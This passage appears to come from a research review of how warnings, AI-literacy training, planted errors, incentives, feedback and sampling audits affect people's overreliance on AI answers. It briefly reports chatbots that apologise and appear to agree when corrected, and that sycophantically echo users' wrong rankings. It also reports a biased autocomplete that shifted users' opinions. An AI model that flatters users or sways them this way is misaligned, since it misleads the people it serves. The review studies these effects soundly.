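The highlighting experiment cited by Warren and colleagues fits this objection. The highlighting that Villavicencio and colleagues tested had the reverse problem, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People who got Ghosh and colleagues' assumption questions had the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance, but neither rate clearly differed from that of people who got no questions.

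Source links without explanations are the clearest exception to the objection, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Numerical confidence scores can also be an exception, at least in the laboratory. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to use them to tell right answers from wrong ones, though the scores were unusually informative and participants got feedback after every round.

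The table compares the designs from experiments with language models in which researchers measured acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Arrows show the change from the same AI without the design.

| Design | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Time cost | Does the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One uncertainty score (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 55%, no clear change | 83% → 77%, no clear change | No clear change | Not tested |
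| Score for each step (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 52% | 83% → 82%, no clear change | No clear change | Not tested |
| Highlighted words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 57% | 83% → 89% | No clear change | Not tested |
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% | 2 to 10 seconds per question | Not tested |
| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% | 11 to 30 seconds per question | Not tested |
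| Explanation and sources (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 77% | 67% → 80% | 15 to 33 seconds per question | Not tested |
| Questions about assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | Similar workload | Not tested |

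## Training, warnings, incentives and feedback

Schools and employers that want people to check a chatbot's answers can warn them, train them, reward careful work, or show them afterwards which answers were wrong. They usually can't redesign the chatbot. A warning takes one line of text, but someone has to spend time every week finding out which answers were wrong.

### A notice under every answer

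ChatGPT's standard notice reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases, read an argument, supposedly from ChatGPT, for the other diagnosis, and could then change their answer. Students changed 15.3% of their diagnoses without the notice and 15.9% with it.

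The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so the trial shows whether the notice made students more cautious, but not whether it helped them spot errors. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people give it in similar experiments, so a warning could not have lowered that weight much.

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested a stronger message. Its 131 participants sorted geometric shapes or told real photographs from AI-generated ones, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers told some of them to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. They followed 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the right advice, compared with 46% and 86% in the other group. Taking into account how each group had done alone, the sceptical group gained slightly less from right advice than the other group and was not clearly better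 at resisting wrong advice.

Those participants read the instruction once, at the start. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a disclaimer attached to the advice itself. It also tested highlighting uncertain words and giving advice that implied an answer without stating it. The 400 participants worked on two law-school reasoning problems and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. The three designs generally reduced overreliance but tended to make people follow good advice less. Only the disclaimer improved people's choices about when to rely on the AI, and only on the reasoning problems.

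*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. Participants classified tissue samples with an AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. In the first experiment, people told nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of those samples, compared with 20% for people told it was 80% correct and 13% for people told it was 20% wrong. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the accuracy, but the difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance.

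In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut misclassifications from about 30% to 17%. It did not make people noticeably worse on samples that the AI labelled correctly. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants, the warning cut misclassifications only from 35% to 32%. People who worked without the AI misclassified 4%.

In that last experiment, the warned group misclassified 15% after the AI was gone, and the unwarned group misclassified 24%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection, because only the unwarned group did clearly worse than people who had never used the AI. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not clearly differ, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion.

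### Why a general warning can't identify an error

A notice that appears under every answer is equally likely to appear under a right answer and a wrong one. Bayes' rule shows why it can't help anyone choose between them:

Odds that an answer is wrong, given a warning = odds before the warning × (share of wrong answers with a warning / share of right answers with a warning)

Suppose an AI gets 10 of 100 answers wrong. If all 100 answers carry a warning, a flagged answer still has a 10% chance of being wrong. But if the warning appears on 8 of the 10 wrong answers and only 9 of the 90 right ones, a flagged answer has a 47% chance of being wrong, and a person who checks only the 17 flagged answers will look at 8 of the 10 errors.

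A general warning can still improve average calibration. Someone who thought the AI was right 99% of the time may lower that figure after reading that it makes mistakes. A warning can also prompt people to check the AI's answer, which helps if they can easily spot the error. That may explain the better results with tissue samples, which people classified almost perfectly without help. Someone who can't spot the errors in a chatbot's account of tenancy law may only become more doubtful about all of it.

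A warning can describe where an AI tends to fail without flagging individual answers. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of 18 experiments, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They thought descriptions of where an AI tends to fail were more promising. They cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. For example, a user who is warned that a chatbot often gets filing deadlines wrong would know to check any deadline it gives.

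Most of the experiments Blanchard and colleagues reviewed recorded only whether people relied on the AI's answer. So when a warning fails, researchers often can't tell whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

### Knowing that the AI is biased

An AI can also influence people without making a claim they could check. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an AI offered to complete their sentences. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers had given the AI a political slant, and participants' opinions moved towards it.

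In the study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, the researchers told some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in participants' opinions, according to The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased*, which quotes Cornell's Mor Naaman as saying that "nothing helped". These questions have no correct answers, so the shift isn't a loss of calibration. But it suggests that people who know about a bias can't necessarily correct for it, and those who believe they have may be too sure that their opinions are their own.

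A warning did have an effect in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question differed from the consensus among economists. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation, and was less persuasive when the researchers had warned people that its training data favoured the political party they opposed.

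One reason for the difference may be that people in a debate know someone is trying to persuade them, while people accepting a suggested end to a sentence are busy writing. The successful warning also gave people a partisan reason to resist, but it didn't help them tell good arguments from bad ones. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to be truthful and argue for the economists' view, so the warning mostly led people to resist advice that economists would call correct.

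### Teaching facts and practising checks

Courses on AI often teach how language models work and why they make mistakes. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short version of such a course on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Half, chosen at random, read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it, with screenshots of its mistakes. The others read only a general introduction. All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

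Students who read the full text accepted 49% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also accepted only 63% of the right ones, compared with 81%. The gap between the two acceptance rates was about 14 points with the full text and 25 without it. Students who read the full text had become warier of ChatGPT and, if anything, worse at telling its good answers from its bad ones, but they felt they had learned how to use it wisely.

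With so few students, the exact sizes mean little, and the training was only a text that takes four minutes to read. Longer training doesn't guarantee protection either. The physicians tested by Qazi and colleagues had completed 20 hours of AI training and still did much worse with flawed advice.

Practising with AI may help people more than being taught facts about it. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school that covered how language models fail and had pupils practise with a chatbot. Pupils predicted whether a question would get a good answer, asked it, judged the reply, and then revised the question or continued the conversation.

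Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who hadn't worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of the suggestions left out information it needed. Workshop pupils used 52% of these poor suggestions, compared with 67% for the other pupils. There was no clear difference in how often the two groups used good suggestions (74% versus 79%). After using a poor suggestion, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct, and they scored modestly higher on the problems.

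These pupils became more selective, unlike the Estonian students. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the classes may have differed beforehand. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Neither the workshop nor the test covered checking replies against outside sources. The pupils learned to notice an incomplete reply to a vague question, which is easier than noticing a false date in a complete reply.

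Asking the chatbot again can also be a poor check. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) describes how a chatbot may repeat an error when students correct it, or may apologise and appear to agree. If it apologises, students can't tell whether it now has the right information or is only being agreeable.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught chatbot users about AI and how to write better prompts. After this training, the chatbot repeated users' wrong rankings back to them less often and gave better advice, but mistakes they had mentioned earlier in the conversation still carried over into its replies. A source that hasn't seen the user's answer is therefore a better starting point for an independent check.

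### Planting errors on purpose

Teachers and managers can also give people practice by slipping known errors into an AI's output. In a course described in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), pupils built their own chatbots, and a hidden program sometimes rewrote a reply to be fluent but wrong. It did this when another AI judged a pupil's setup vague or inconsistent, and stopped once the setup improved.

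This shows pupils errors they might not meet by chance in a short course. But tying the errors to poor setups could lead pupils to conclude that a well-designed chatbot doesn't need checking. Planting a few errors regardless of the setup would avoid that.

Researchers can also plant errors to measure how well people check an AI's work, which is seldom clear from ordinary use. *EduPanel* (2026) altered some of an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They often disagreed with a bad rating but seldom changed their own ratings as a result.

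At those rates, even a decent reviewer can waste effort on correct ratings. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the experts would object to about 13 of every 100 ratings, but only about 4 of those 13 ratings would be wrong. Reviewers who know this can treat an objection as a reason to look again rather than as proof that the AI is wrong.

Software teams can use the same method to estimate how many bugs they have missed. Suppose a team adds 10 bugs to AI-written code, and reviewers find 6 of them along with 12 real ones. If real bugs are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewers found 60% of both, so the code had about 20 real bugs and about 8 remain. The estimate is rough because the team planted only 10 bugs, and the code could plausibly have had from 14 to 38 real ones. Still, a reviewer who believed they had caught nearly everything would learn that they had not.

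Practice at catching one kind of error probably doesn't carry over to another. In the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who had experienced missed alarms were no better at catching wrong diagnoses. The students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, who had no special training, showed a similar limit. They caught invented references and errors in their own field, computer engineering, but missed flawed reasoning in less familiar subjects. If a hospital planted only wrong drug doses in an AI's notes, its staff might therefore learn to check doses but still overlook missing allergies.

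### Paying people to think for themselves

Even someone who could find an AI's errors may have no reason to try. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model. A worker earns a reward γ for a right answer, pays a penalty β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ to solve the problem alone. The worker does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

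P(AI is right) ≥ P(worker is right) − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a worker earns 10 cents for a right answer, loses 10 cents for a wrong one, and values the effort of working out an answer at 2 cents. A worker who would be right 80% of the time alone should then accept answers from any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, but the worker is behaving sensibly, even though the employer gets less accurate work.

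An employer could correct this by paying a bonus for problems that workers solve correctly on their own. In the example, a bonus of 2.5 cents would make up for the effort. Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people who identified blurry pictures with an AI's help. Everyone saw how confident the AI was and could earn up to £1.80. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. Two other groups earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus a bonus if they had worked it out alone. The bonus was 3 pence on every picture for one of these groups, and 6 pence for the other, but only on pictures where the AI's confidence was low.

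The bonus for working alone on pictures where the AI had low confidence reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. The bonus on every picture led people to pursue it at the expense of accuracy. It rewarded them for working alone even where the AI was likely to be right, much as a general warning makes people doubt good answers along with bad ones. Targeting the bonus works only if the AI's confidence is a fair guide to its accuracy.

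Paying people for accuracy seems to help less than combining payment with feedback. In two experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, small payments raised the share of questions that people using AI answered correctly by 5 to 7 percentage points. When Shaw and Nave combined payment with immediate feedback, people's acceptance of wrong advice fell by about 22 points. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback without payment lowered the share of people who followed an always-wrong AI by 27 points. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the reductions with feedback are far larger than the 2- and 3-point reductions in the less successful warning experiments.

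The threat of blame also gives people a reason to check AI output. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts that punish lawyers for citing invented cases likewise fault them for not checking. Lawyers have kept citing invented cases despite these penalties, perhaps because each lawyer expects not to get caught.

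A firm could ask for evidence of checking before anything goes wrong, for instance by having lawyers attach the first page of every case they cite. This would work best if people couldn't produce the evidence without doing the check. A lawyer can sign a form marked "verified" without checking anything, and Bainbridge warned that operators can fill in a log without noticing what the numbers are.

### Where feedback can come from

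Some jobs provide feedback on their own, and others need someone to arrange it. Programmers can arrange it by writing a test before they look at the AI's code, using a result they already know, such as an invoice total they worked out by hand. If the AI writes both the code and the test, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and the test will then pass even though the code is wrong.

Forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known. A manager who asks an AI which customers will pay late could write down each of the AI's predictions and their own confidence in it, then compare both with the payments three months later. A reliable comparison takes many predictions. With 25 made at 80% confidence, the share that come true can easily be 16 percentage points too high or too low by chance. Narrowing that margin to 5 points takes about 250 predictions.

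For most other work, someone has to check a sample of answers. In the trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by an AI tutor and flagged five with factual errors, or about 0.1%. They may have missed some, but even if they caught only 44% of the errors, like the experts who reviewed the teaching videos, the true number would be about 11, or 0.3%. A tutor who knew the error rate was this low could reasonably spend less time checking arithmetic and more time considering whether the message would help the pupil.

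### Auditing twenty answers

Suppose a housing advice office uses a chatbot to draft replies to tenants, and its staff accept about 300 replies a week. Every Friday, a staff member picks 20 accepted replies at random and checks each against the official guidance. This week 3 are wrong, so the estimated error rate is 15%.

Twenty answers can't settle the rate very precisely. A standard formula for the range of plausible rates is

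Range = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of answers that were wrong (0.15), n is the number checked (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence level. The result is roughly 5% to 36%. If the staff had been 95% sure of the answers they accepted, they were probably overconfident. Chance could also explain the errors, because an office with a true error rate of 5% would find three or more in about 8% of such audits.

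The staff should next look at what the three errors have in common. Suppose 6 of the 20 answers gave a legal deadline, and all three errors were among those 6. If errors fell at random, this would happen only about 2% of the time. But the staff noticed the pattern after seeing the errors, and they might have noticed instead that all three answers were long or came from the same day. They can test the pattern fairly on next week's sample.

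In the meantime, they can check an answer only when the check is likely to save more than it costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs $50 to fix, and a check costs $5 and catches 80% of errors. Checking is then worthwhile when more than 12.5% of answers are wrong. At the average error rate of 15%, a check saves $6, but the savings vary between answers. Checking a deadline saves about $20, while checking another answer may save almost nothing, so checking selectively is better than checking everything.

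The office should therefore look up every deadline from now on and keep sampling the other answers. Fourteen answers without an error are still consistent with an error rate of about 22%, which would justify checking them all. If 14 more are right the following week, the highest plausible rate falls to about 12%, just below the break-even point. The staff can then stop routine checks on those answers, but should keep checking a small sample in case the error rate changes.

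*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani, 2026) reviews a similar approach for automated systems, which can adjust how much they rely on a language model as evidence about its performance builds up. Engineers have long treated noisy sensors this way. What these systems need to estimate depends on the model's task, just as the housing office needs one error rate for deadlines and another for everything else.

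An audit of accepted answers can't show how many good answers staff rejected. To find underreliance, the audit would also have to include some rejected answers. The auditor needs a better method than the original reader used. An auditor who only rereads the answers will miss the same fluently worded errors, and finding no errors will make everyone overconfident.

### How the interventions compare

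Each arrow in the table goes from the result for people without the intervention to the result for people with it. The experiments used different tasks and AI error rates, so the direction of each change is more informative than its exact size.

| Intervention | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Time cost | Duration of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard notice (Kıyak and colleagues) | Not scored; 15% → 16% of diagnoses changed | Not scored | One line to read | No effect found |
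| Instruction to stay sceptical (Peters and Scharlau) | 46% → 44%, no clear change | 86% → 85%, no clear change | One instruction to read | No clear benefit found |
| Disclaimer with the advice (Bo and colleagues) | Generally lower | Tended to be lower | One line to read | Tested in one sitting |
| General warning, second experiment (Vicente and Matute) | 30% → 17% | Almost unchanged | One screen to read | Still present minutes later, without the AI |
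| General warning, third experiment (Vicente and Matute) | 35% → 32%, no clear change | Almost unchanged | One screen to read | Uncertain once the AI was gone |
| Text of facts about ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | 56% → 49%, no clear change | 81% → 63% | About 3 extra minutes | Tested immediately |
| Workshop with practice (Clerc and colleagues) | Poor suggested questions: 67% → 52% | Good suggested questions: 79% → 74%, no clear change | 2 hours | Present after 2 days |
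| Practice with missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | Missed a silent fault: 80% → 18%; no better on wrong diagnoses | Not measured | A training session with ten faults | Groups similar after one more missed alarm |
| Bonus on low-confidence items (Holstein and colleagues) | Lower | Overall accuracy rose | Extra effort on doubtful items | Tested in one sitting |
| Payment and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 80% → 58% | 88% → 92% | One result to read per puzzle | Tested in one sitting |
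| Feedback alone (Jones and colleagues, third experiment) | 48% → 21% if the AI had always been wrong; 38% → 67% if it had always been right | Not tested | One result to read per conversation | Tested in one sitting |
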